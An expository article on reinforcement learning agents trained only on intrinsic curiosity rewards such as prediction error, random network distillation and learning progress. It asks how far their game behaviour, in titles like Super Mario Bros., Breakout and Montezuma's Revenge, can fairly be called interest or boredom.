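# Signs of interest and boredom in the behavior of agents trained only on curiosity

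## How an agent can learn with no reward from its world

Curiosity-driven learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a reward that it computes for itself. Researchers call the program an agent and usually place it in a video game or a simulated building. It earns no points for playing well and has no task to finish. Its reward depends only on its own experience and is high, for example, when it encounters something rare or something it failed to predict. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to build what he called curiosity and boredom into neural networks that control behavior. According to Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), his main point was that the mechanism that learns to pursue an ordinary goal can also do this, without separate machinery.

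Agents trained only on curiosity move on from places they have mastered, tend to stay alive, and can watch a flickering screen for a long time. Some play with objects. It is natural to describe this behavior as interest and boredom. How well the description fits depends on what the agents compute, what they do under controlled conditions, and what the two words mean when applied to people and animals.

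### The learning loop

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method of improving behavior by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on a game screen, and picks an action, such as a button press. The world changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely.

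"More reward" means more over time, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much the future counts. The agent maximizes the expected value of the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the shorter route. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

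The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. Value can differ greatly from reward. An empty corridor may give no reward but still have a high value because it leads to a room that gives a large one, so a trained agent will walk down it.

### What "reward-free" leaves out

In most reinforcement learning, the reward is extrinsic, meaning that the task sets it. It might be a running game score or a single point for reaching the last room of a maze. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience or learning. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Barto points out that every reward signal in an animal arises inside the body, including the one that follows a pat on the head, and he describes a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. For artificial agents, a rough test is enough. A reward is extrinsic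 if rewriting the game's scoring rule would change it.

Many curious agents receive both kinds. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained their policy on the sum of an intrinsic and an extrinsic term, and dropped the extrinsic term altogether when the agent played Super Mario Bros. A reward-free agent is one that trains without the extrinsic term from start to finish. The name is a little misleading, since such an agent still maximizes a reward, only not one that the task supplies. (Some theorists use "reward-free" for something else. As *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes that line of work, the agent explores first and then plans for rewards that the experimenter reveals afterwards.)

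Removing the score and any goal set from outside does not quite leave an agent with curiosity alone, because game programs also report when an episode, one run from start to reset, has ended. A standard learning algorithm counts all reward after that point as zero, so an agent whose rewards are all positive has a reason to stay alive that has nothing to do with curiosity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which covers 54 games and simulated worlds, explains that in some games, including the brick-breaking game Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score. If the rewards were negative, the agent would learn to end the episode as fast as it could.

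They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, and remarked that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the problem. The sum of future rewards now continues across deaths and resets, which makes it a non-episodic return. After the last life, the game still goes back to its opening screen, and the agent observes that screen like any other. The experimenters use the score to grade the agent, but never to train it.

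### Prediction error, and what to predict

One common curiosity reward is the size of the agent's own mistakes. Next to its policy the agent has a world model, a network that takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts what will come next. Burda and colleagues start from the surprisal of the outcome, −log p, which is large when the model gave that outcome a low probability p. If the model's predictions take the form of a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal reduces, apart from constants, to a squared distance:

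rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, f is the world model's prediction, and xₜ₊₁ is the observation that followed. The function φ turns a picture into a list of numbers called its features. Training pushes the policy to increase the prediction error and the world model to reduce it.

The choice of φ matters a great deal. The simplest option is to leave the image unchanged and predict raw pixels, but this did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues tried it. They suggest that this is because a good model of pixels is hard to learn and because small, unimportant details can make up most of the error. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching them, although their motion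 makes no difference to anything the agent can do.

Pathak and colleagues sort the causes of change in a picture into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it cannot control and that do not affect it (such as moving leaves). Good features should include the first two kinds and leave out the third.

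They get such features by training a network to guess actions. The network encodes two successive views as separate lists of features, then guesses from the lists which action led from the first view to the second. In their maze, built on the game Doom, the possible actions were to move forward, move left, move right, or do nothing. The error of the guess trains both the guessing and the encoding. Leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. These are called inverse-dynamics features because the network works backwards from the change to the action. A separate forward model predicts the next list of features from the current list and the action, and its squared error is the reward. The encoder also shrinks the agent's input, from four gray frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, to 288 numbers.

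The argument for these features is stronger on what they leave out than on what they keep. Training the encoder to guess the action encourages it to represent what the agent controls. It does much less to encourage representing the other driver's vehicle, which can matter a great deal and still reveal nothing about the last button press. Burda and colleagues list as a possible weakness that the features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect. The features also don't remove every kind of noise. *CIG* (2026), a paper on a rival exploration reward, notes that the bonus is still a raw prediction error, so real randomness in what follows an action can still affect it.

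Burda and colleagues also tried a much cruder φ, a network with random connections that they never trained. Its features stay fixed, whereas learned features change during training, which changes the reward too. The random features did surprisingly well, and the inverse-dynamics features beat them in only 55% of the Atari games. In these games, at least, the choice of features matters less than predicting features instead of pixels.

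### Novelty, information and progress

A novelty reward needs no prediction of what comes next. In a world with few enough states to count, the agent keeps a tally n of its visits to each state and receives

r = 1/√n

so that the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. On a game screen the tally is of little use, because hardly any picture comes up twice in exactly the same form. One repair is the pseudo-count. As Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, explain it, a predictor assigns each observation a probability, and the amount by which that probability changes after one more sighting tells how many sightings there have effectively been.

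Random network distillation (RND) gets at novelty by another route. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take one network with random connections, the target, and freeze it. A second network, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to give the same output as the target. The reward is the remaining gap:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

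where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The gap is small for pictures like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. To check this the researchers used images of handwritten digits, mixing many zeros with varying numbers of some other digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller was its error on new examples of it. This also bears on an obvious objection, that a good enough predictor would copy the target perfectly, even for pictures it had never met, and the reward would vanish everywhere at once. Ordinary training did not generalize that far.

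RND is easy to confuse with prediction error in random features because both use a frozen random network, but they predict different things. With random features, a world model predicts the features of the next observation, which may depend on chance. The RND predictor instead predicts the frozen network's output for an observation the agent has already received, which is always the same for a given observation.

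Information gain rewards a change in belief. Suppose the agent holds a probability for each way its world might work, q before an observation and p after it. The gain is

r = Σ p · log₂(p/q)

summed over the possible worlds. If two worlds are equally likely and an observation settles which one is real, the gain is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. Watching a coin that the agent already knows to be fair gains it nothing, however long the coin goes on surprising it. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat information gain as the ideal curiosity reward, but the ideal is seldom practical. The agent would need an explicit list of possible worlds and would have to revise its belief in all of them after every step, and for rich environments that calculation is generally out of reach.

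Learning progress is a more modest relative. It pays for the fall in prediction error:

r = (error before learning) − (error after learning)

In the version that Elmoznino and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, the world model predicts a transition, trains on it and predicts it again, and the reward is the improvement in log probability. If the error drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the reward is 0.5. If the error stays at 0.9 or is already zero, there is no reward. This method takes a lot of computation because the agent has to measure its own improvement repeatedly while it acts. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do this, which helps explain why so many of the best-known experiments use plain prediction error or RND.

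All these rewards change as the agent learns, and their size differs greatly between games. Burda and colleagues therefore divided the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies in both of their 2018 studies. The policy receives this relative reward, so the same raw reward may affect it differently early and late in training. A high reward under any of these formulas does not guarantee that the agent has found the most informative thing to do, and Viteri and colleagues prove this for several of them.

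### What interest and boredom mean

In people, interest is sustained and selective engagement with something, and it usually feels attractive. Boredom is wanting to be engaged but finding nothing engaging, and it usually feels unpleasant. This definition follows *The Unengaged Mind*, a 2012 article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* that combined several older theories and described boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity."

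"Interest" and "boredom" each refer to a behavior, a function and a feeling. The behavior is what an observer can see. An interested person keeps at one thing and passes over others, while a bored person breaks off and turns to something else. The function is how the state guides action. Noba's *Knowledge Emotions*, a teaching text, calls interest an emotion that motivates exploration and learning. According to *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*, boredom is a signal to explore that lowers the value of the current activity and raises sensitivity to reward in general. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes boredom as pushing a person away from a situation that offers little information, in no particular direction, and curiosity as pulling the person toward a definite source of information. The feeling is what it is like to be in the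 state, which is pleasant for interest and unpleasant for boredom.

The three do not always occur together. A passenger whose train is late may be bored without leaving the platform, and a reader may put down an absorbing book because the doorbell rang. So disengagement, a lasting fall in the time spent on something that is still available, is not all there is to boredom and does not prove it.

The records of an artificial agent consist of observations, actions, rewards and prediction errors, and they are direct evidence only of behavior. A claim about function needs further support, for instance from experiments that change only the reward. Neither the records nor the theory behind them show whether the agent feels anything. Barto observes that feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness are not part of the standard account of reinforcement learning. He also warns against equating such an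 agent with a whole animal, since it corresponds at most to the part of an animal that handles learning from reward. Boredom presents a particular gap because a squared error cannot fall below zero, so the agent gets almost no reward in a place it has mastered but no penalty for being there.

What an observer can measure is a behavioral signature, a pattern of action that might count as a sign of interest or boredom. Four of them recur in work on curious agents:

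- leaving mastered regions, visible in the number of rooms or levels an agent reaches and the time it spends in old ones;
- avoiding death, although survival itself earns nothing;
- staying with noisy screens, where the picture changes at random and there is nothing to learn;
- playing with objects, which experimenters can count, for example as bounces of a ball.

When an agent leaves a room it has mastered, that looks like boredom, and when it lingers at a screen or over an object, that looks like interest. Avoiding death doesn't at first seem like either.

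## What each curiosity formula predicts

Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) uses "boredom" to mean a change in behavior that he expected to follow from the reward itself. The controller, which corresponds to the policy of later agents, receives the world model's prediction error as its reward, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, it usually gets better at predicting them, so the reward shrinks and the controller has less reason to repeat the actions that led there. It gets "bored," as Schmidhuber puts it, and turns to parts of the world that the model still cannot predict. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) restates this reasoning.

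The program in this design computes an error and an estimate of future error, but nothing in it represents boredom. Schmidhuber uses "boredom" to describe what happens to the behavior as the error falls. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes the design as a zero-sum game between two networks, in which the controller's reward is the world model's loss.

Schmidhuber saw that this controller would get stuck on anything truly random, such as leaves moving in a breeze. He also wanted a system that would take up easy material before hard material, and the two can't be distinguished by the size of the error. His second design therefore rewards improvement. It adds a confidence network that learns to estimate the world model's error in a given situation. Both networks adjust after each observation, and the reward is the resulting decrease in the estimated error, which is negative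 if the estimate rises. The controller maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. This is an early form of learning progress. Schmidhuber tested it in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly by fixed rules and partly at random. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. This is good evidence that the agent gathered useful data, but Schmidhuber compared it only with random search, so the experiment does not show how much the second design improved on the first.

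*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) puts the same idea in terms of data compression. The agent finds data beautiful if it can already compress them well, but "known beauty is boring," and its interest depends on how fast the compression improves.

### Boredom as devaluation

A later model, described in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019), gives boredom its own component. It draws on a familiar effect in animal learning, in which food loses value for an animal that has eaten its fill. Knowledge the agent has already taken in likewise becomes less valuable to it, and Yu, Chang and Kanai identify this devaluation with boredom. In the title, "homeo" refers to a pull toward familiar, predictable states and "heterostatic" to a push away from them.

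The agent has two predictors. The forward model is given the agent's chosen action and predicts the next state. The meta-model predicts the next state without being given the action, so it can only learn what follows from the agent's usual behavior. The distance between the two predictions is large when the action leads to a state the meta-model did not predict. This distance is a sum of the same form as the one for information gain. Training the meta-model reduces the distance, which is the boredom half of the algorithm. The agent's reward is the size of this reduction, which Yu and colleagues call devaluation progress. They compare the process to a game in which the thrower has to throw differently to keep the game going once the catcher can anticipate every throw.

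In a test of the model, agents steered an object around a simulated square in which one spot pulled the object in and others pushed it away. There was no outside reward and no end state. Each agent had 30,000 steps to collect its own data, and each type of agent had 128 runs. After further training on those data, the forward model's error was 1.24% for the boredom agent, 1.29% for an agent rewarded for ordinary learning progress, and 22% for random movement.

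The gap between the first two agents is statistically reliable but small, and they explored the square equally well. Yu and colleagues also recorded the boredom agent's rewards and gave random samples of them to other agents, matching only the time step. These rewards were unrelated to what the other agents had just done or learned, yet those agents explored as widely and ended with an error of 1.30%, which makes it harder to attribute the boredom agent's results to its boredom component. In this world, that component made hardly any visible difference to behavior.

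### The corridor, the blocks and the screen

The differences between the formulas are easier to see in an invented world with three places. Suppose the agent can move between them without penalty and has learned roughly how much reward its next visit to each will bring.

| Place | Prediction error on successive visits | Fall in error between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.02 |
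| Pile of blocks | 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Random screen | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, … | 0, 0, … |

An agent whose reward is its prediction error goes to the screen and stays there, because the reward is 1.00 on every visit to the screen and never more than 0.80 at the blocks. Without the screen, the agent behaves much as Schmidhuber first described. It goes to the blocks and stays until its error there falls below 0.10, the reward for a first visit to the corridor.

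A learning-progress agent earns no reward from the screen. It prefers the blocks, where it gains 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.10. When the next gain there drops below 0.05, the corridor becomes the better choice and the agent leaves. Its error at the blocks is still around 0.3, several times its highest error in the corridor. This agent can therefore leave something it has not mastered because it is no longer improving fast enough. A prediction-error agent would have stayed. An observer might call both agents bored when they eventually leave the blocks, but they leave at different times and for different reasons.

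The example simplifies the screen, since the error on a real one would vary from visit to visit. If the error drops from 1.3 to 0.7 by chance, a learning-progress agent receives a reward of 0.6. Schmidhuber's sum includes negative changes, so it subtracts the 0.6 when the error goes back up to 1.3. If the formula counted only improvements, it would reward the agent for watching noise.

An agent that learns to ignore the screen may also give up on a puzzle it could learn. If the error on a puzzle stays at 1.00 for the first ten visits and then falls quickly, the agent's record over those ten visits is identical to its record at the screen, so it has no more reason to persist with the puzzle than with the screen. Schmidhuber (2010) uses an easier example, in which blue boxes contain white noise and the controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. There, the agent can use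 the color to predict where learning is possible.

### Counting views and gaining information

Suppose a novelty agent with a reward of 1/√n has looked at one unchanging view 5,000 times. It gets about 1/√5000, or 0.014, for another look. If it had instead spent those 5,000 looks on a screen that shows 50 pictures in random order, it would have seen each picture about 100 times and would get about 1/√100, or 0.1, which is seven times as much. The reward at the screen also falls, but takes about 250,000 looks to reach 0.014.

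If the corridor and the blocks each offer a single view, the novelty agent can choose among 52 views, and the count reward pushes it toward seeing all of them equally often. It would spend about 96% of its time at the screen and make regular trips to the other two places. The prediction-error agent never leaves the screen, though someone who watched for only a few minutes might not notice the difference. If the screen never repeated a picture, exact counting would give a reward of 1 for every look, so the novelty agent would never leave either.

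Information gain should resemble learning progress here, because a screen gives no more reward once the agent knows its odds. But learning the odds can take a long time. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents in a grid of floor tiles, walls, lava and ice, where the ice made them slide in random directions. Over 10,000 steps, the agent with an information-gain reward discovered more of the grid than any other, but it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it, and often slid into the lava. According to the formula, the ice should become less attractive over time, because each slide changes the estimated odds less than the one before. This should happen more slowly than with a floor tile, which the agent can learn to predict in a few visits.

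Mantiuk and colleagues also tried empowerment, a reward for being in states where the agent's choice of action strongly determines what happens next. That agent never left its starting place, as one would expect from a reward that measures control and does not decline with familiarity. An intrinsic reward predicts something like boredom only if it declines with experience.

### What a death costs

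In most games, dying sends the agent back to a place it has already been. The agent should avoid dying if its discounted return, as described in the previous section, would be lower from that place than from where it is now.

Suppose the agent has reached a frontier, a new part of the game that pays 0.5 per step. In reality the reward would fall as the agent learned, but let it stay at 0.5 forever and let the discount factor γ be 0.99. The value of staying there is

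0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If the agent dies, it must first cross 100 steps of familiar ground that pay only 0.01 each, after which it is back at the frontier. The value just after death is

0.01 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 50 ≈ 0.6 + 18.3 = 18.9

so a death costs the agent about 31. It earns no reward for survival as such. What it loses is the time it spends on ground where there is little left to learn. If the return stopped at death, as it does in standard training, the agent would lose the full 50.

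The gap between the two ways of counting grows much larger with a longer horizon. At γ = 0.999, the frontier is worth 500 and a death lowers the return by about 47, because the agent loses roughly 0.5 per step for 100 steps and then carries on as before. If the return stopped at death, the loss would be 500. Leaving the end-of-episode signal in place can therefore make an agent look far more protective of its life than its curiosity alone would make it.

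The result changes completely in other worlds. If every place pays 0.01, the value is 1 before death and 1 after it, so death costs nothing as long as the return continues. A thoroughly mastered game should leave the agent indifferent between living and dying. Now suppose the game reshuffles its opening level at every reset, so that the first 100 steps are always fresh and pay 0.8 each. The value after death is then

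0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 50 ≈ 50.7 + 18.3 = 69.0

which is 19 more than the agent gets by staying alive. It should seek death. It would do better still to die every time it got back to the frontier, which would bring the value close to 80.

Burda and colleagues described death without an end-of-episode signal as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring," and found that their trained agents did avoid dying. The calculation implies that this finding depends on the design of the games, most of which restart from the same place.

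### Leaving without dislike

In all these examples, the agent leaves because something else is worth more, not because its reward has fallen to a particular level. Suppose a room gives an agent a reward of 0.3 per step forever, which is worth 30 at γ = 0.99. If everywhere else gives 0.1 per step, the agent stays. If another room gives 0.5 per step, which is worth 50 on arrival, the agent should go there as long as the trip takes no more than 50 unrewarded steps, since 0.99⁵⁰ × 50 is just over 30. At 51 steps it should stay. Whether the agent leaves a room therefore depends on what rewards are available elsewhere and how far away they are, so a designer does not have to specify how boring a place must become before the agent leaves.

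Nor does the place have to become unpleasant. A squared error cannot fall below zero, which might seem to rule out anything like the discomfort of boredom. But the sign of the reward makes no difference to what the agent should do. Subtract 1 from every reward in the first death example. The frontier then pays −0.5 per step and the familiar ground −0.99. Every value drops by exactly 100, to −50 for staying alive and about −81 for dying, and the difference between them is still 31. An agent for which every moment is a penalty and one for which every moment is a small reward would make the same choices. (This holds only while the return continues across deaths.)

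The same goes for the model by Yu and colleagues, although they cite studies in which bored people report negative feelings. Their algorithm devalues states but does not penalize the agent for being in a devalued state, and the agent moves on without such a penalty.

### When nothing is left to learn

Once a learning-progress agent in a closed world has learned everything there, all its rewards are zero and every course of action has the same value. The formula therefore favors neither resting nor searching.

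What the agent does next depends on other parts of its design. Schmidhuber's 1991 algorithm chooses a random action some of the time, so it would keep wandering. An agent that divides its reward by a running estimate of the reward's spread, as Burda and colleagues' agents did, may keep busy for a while because the division magnifies whatever small errors remain. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an objective that subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering from learning progress. When progress is zero, only the penalties are left, so the agent does best by doing as little of each as it can. According to Yu and colleagues, an agent whose actions no longer bring in new information could save energy by doing nothing, or it could develop new behavior to produce outcomes it has not seen. They built their model around the second option but present it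 as a choice.

A bored person in a bare waiting room would probably behave differently. They would still want to be engaged, so one would expect them to fidget, pace, reread the fire instructions and try the door. Yu and colleagues likewise suppose that boredom leads people to seek more varied experience when nothing prevents them. They acknowledge that the physical evidence is mixed, since some studies link boredom to a faster heart rate and higher skin conductance while others link it to low arousal.

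An experiment could distinguish the two predictions. As a closed place runs out of things to learn, a restless person should search harder, while an agent with one of these formulas should have less and less reason to prefer searching to anything else. If acting carries a penalty, the agent should slow down. Its behavior looks most like a bored person's when it can go somewhere with more to learn.

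To become restless in an empty room, an agent would need something more, such as a signal that grows while it learns nothing and pushes it to act. Schöfer, Danckert and colleagues (2025) take a step toward this in *The Regulatory Character of Boredom in AI*. They treat boredom as a functional emotion that helps regulate human behavior, and work toward a self-regulating system built from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

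## How reward-free agents behave in video games

Pathak and colleagues tested an agent in two games, Doom and Super Mario Bros. The agent received no reward from the games, only from its prediction error in inverse-dynamics features. In Doom, played as a first-person maze, it learned to walk down corridors instead of bumping into walls. It often crossed the whole map within an episode of 2,100 steps, although the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away by the best route. A randomly moving agent explored much less and tended to get stuck against walls. The evidence for this difference is mostly maps of three episodes by the curious agent and two by the random one.

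In Mario, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill and dodge enemies with no reward for doing so, probably because dying would have sent it back to familiar parts of the level. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through. Jumping across takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that never completes the sequence gets no information about the rest of the level. A viewer might mistake this inability to make the jump for a loss of interest in going further.

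### Fifty-four environments

A year later, Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two tasks with simulated physics, and two versions of a 3D maze, one with a television. In most environments, a single agent learned from 128 copies of the game running at once. The experimenters usually trained it three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

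In most of the Atari games plotted in detail, the score rose during training, though the agents never received it as a reward. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the 48 games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of the training period, 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, and these percentages don't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones.

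In Breakout, some curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. The player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears and earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that the remaining wall becomes more irregular and harder to predict the longer the ball stays in play, so an agent that seeks prediction error keeps hitting bricks and earns points as a by-product. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. For example, they could have made the bricks grow back at once, which would have allowed the same rallies without making the wall more complicated.

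Burda and colleagues' Mario agent got much further than the one from 2017. They attribute this to training about 100 times as long and to a better learning algorithm. With 2,048 copies of the game instead of 128, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Its curiosity was still based on prediction error, so how far a curious agent gets depends heavily on how well it learns. The extra copies also gave it 16 times as much play to learn from at each update, and the researchers don't claim that it learned more from the same amount of play.

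The two physics tasks had no useful score. In one, the agent controlled a paddle near two balls and learned to intercept and hit them. The experimenters counted the bounces. In the other, the agent controlled an ant-like robot with eight joints and developed something like a walk. The robot's progress was hard to measure because the usual score is distance along a track, which a curious agent has no reason to follow.

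Two-player Pong had no meaningful score, since curiosity drove both paddles and every point won on one side was lost on the other. Burda and colleagues measured episode length instead. The rallies grew until they exposed a fault in the emulator, the program that imitates the old game console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle randomly through background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the policy broke down. This fault, rather than a leap in skill, caused the sudden jump in the graph of episode length. Before the fault, the graph shows no sign of disengagement, as the agent kept rallying for longer and longer.

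In a few games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be because the points have little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores badly. A low score could result from either, but in the first case the agent could still be exploring energetically.

A later result suggests that Atlantis itself was not the obstacle. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained an agent on intrinsic reward alone, using a world model made of small competing modules. It scored 47,540 in Atlantis, compared with 9,800 for the older method and about 10,000 for random play, and beat the older method in 16 of 18 games. But death ended the episode in all their experiments, which gives an agent a reason to survive apart from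 curiosity. That incentive probably doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, since both seem to have had it. Santana and colleagues also found that when they normalized the images as in the 2018 study, the older method's policy typically collapsed after 50 million training steps, so a low score can also mean that training has broken down.

### What scores and videos leave out

Burda and colleagues call the score "just a proxy" for exploration, and one-player Pong shows why. As training went on, episodes grew longer but the score leveled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win points. Someone looking only at the score would have concluded that the agent's behavior had stopped changing.

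Both research teams also published videos. Unlike scores, videos can show how an agent moves and what it returns to, but the researchers choose the clips, and a viewer who has been told that an agent is curious may see curiosity in almost anything it does. An ethologist, a scientist who studies animal behavior, would define the behaviors in advance ("picks up the key," "turns back at the door") and count them in a random sample of recordings. A second observer would then repeat the count without knowing which agent was which. Neither team reports doing anything like this. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, find the same gap across the field, where researchers still evaluate agents mainly by reward curves and make little use of methods developed for studying animals.

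Some recent studies measure more. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, trained two kinds of reward-free agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, with 13 runs of each. They recorded how much of the map each agent visited and which achievements it unlocked. The achievements cover every meaningful change a player can bring about in the game, so they come closer to a record of behavior than a running score does. On most measures, both kinds of agents did worse than an agent rewarded for achievements and for its health. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds, and its measures include how many positions the agent visits and how random its choices are. (Its agents could also earn a rare extrinsic reward, so they were not reward-free.)

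These measures capture interest better than boredom, because a map of the places an agent has visited doesn't show how long it stayed with anything or what it gave up first.

### Games designed to hold attention

The designers of Mario repeatedly put something new a little further to the right, and made the game harder at a pace a beginner could manage. Any player drawn to new things will therefore go right, whatever draws it to them. If a curious agent and a child both run to the right, try the pipes and press on to the next level, their similar play is weak evidence that they have similar motives. Burda and colleagues offer this kind of design as a reason why following curiosity so often raises the score, and compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who also guide people through a space.

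The order of the levels may also affect how far an agent gets. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level, then for 1.5 million more iterations on the second, with curiosity as its only reward. It covered an average distance of 466 on the second level, compared with 400 for an agent trained for 1.5 million iterations on that level alone. They suggest that the first level is a relatively safe place to learn to move, jump and kill enemies, and note that designers order levels this way on purpose. The benefit is less clear when the agent trained only on the second level gets more training. After 3.5 million iterations, it averaged 456, which is within the margin of error of 466, although fewer of its attempts got past a distance of 600 (28%, compared with 43% for the agent that started on the first level).

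Researchers could cut the levels into pieces and shuffle them to test whether the behavior comes from the agent or from the game's design. The agent would meet the same enemies and terrain, but not in an order chosen to keep a person playing. If its behavior still looked like a child's, the design of the levels would be a weaker explanation.

Newer game studies offer indirect evidence that curious agents can explore widely without a fixed series of levels to guide them. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so nobody has laid out a path through it, although people did design its tools and the order in which a player can make them. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. The paper reports that this agent covers more ground than earlier methods in Craftax-Classic,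 a game of the same type as Crafter, and in mazes and object-handling tasks.

Good design is not enough for a curious agent to finish a game. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude that Game Boy titles such as Pokémon and The Legend of Zelda, which have held the attention of many children, are too complex for an agent to complete on curiosity alone.

### Do the agents lose interest?

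Most of this evidence concerns what attracts an agent. Disengagement is harder to find.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors, keys and deadly traps, using only the reward from random network distillation (RND). The agents found more than half of the rooms. Their scores also rose at first, because reaching new rooms sometimes requires actions that earn points, such as picking up a key. With the settings that explored the most rooms, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. But the scores did not stay consistently high. According to Burda and colleagues, the agent got its best scores when it interacted with some of the objects, and it had no incentive to keep doing so once this became repetitive.

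The RND formula predicts that after enough training, picking up the key will give almost no reward, even though the key is back in its place at the start of every game. If the agent then leaves the key alone, its behavior counts as full disengagement.

The published graphs, however, show scores and numbers of rooms, not how often the agents touched each object. The scores could also have fallen because the agents spent more time in rooms with no points to win, or because learning one thing made the policy worse at another. It would help to count how often an agent picks up the key at each stage of training and compare this with the curiosity reward the key still gives. A second group of agents could then train with a predictor that stops learning early, so that the key keeps its reward. If only these agents kept picking up the key, the fading reward would be the likely reason the others stopped.

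Ashok and colleagues trained an agent that compares each new screen with the screens in its memory and earns more reward the less the new screen resembles its closest match. They emptied the memory at the start of every episode, so screens from earlier episodes counted as new again. The agents often learned a single route to one highly rewarded event, such as entering a new map. To get more variety, Ashok and colleagues trained several generations of agents in a row and filled each generation's memory with the screens that earlier ones had seen, so that later agents could earn reward only for screens unlike those. This was not a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that an agent can tire of something over many episodes only if its reward depends on what happened in earlier ones.

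Some repetition persists even when the reward has a long memory. Burda and colleagues observed RND agents that also received the game score. Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such dangerous moments are difficult to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If so, an object that is hard to handle should hold an agent's attention longer than an easy one. The score may also have influenced these agents' behavior, so they are weaker evidence about curiosity than the reward-free agents.

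Mohamed and colleagues analyze a simplified version of their method mathematically and find no easily reached equilibrium in which an agent would settle. In theory, the places it visits should therefore keep changing for as long as it trains.

### Boredom over a year of play

These agents take far longer to lose interest than a child, who may tire of a toy in ten minutes. Most of the runs in the RND study used 1.97 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, which at the console's 60 frames per second is a little over a year of continuous play. This play was split across 128 copies of the game, or about three days per copy. Each copy ran for 128 steps, about eight and a half seconds, between policy updates.

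A clip of one episode shows what the policy does at one stage of training, so it can't show an agent trained only on curiosity becoming bored in the way the reward formula predicts. To see disengagement, an observer would have to compare episodes from different stages and find that the agent picks up a key in the game less often in the later ones.

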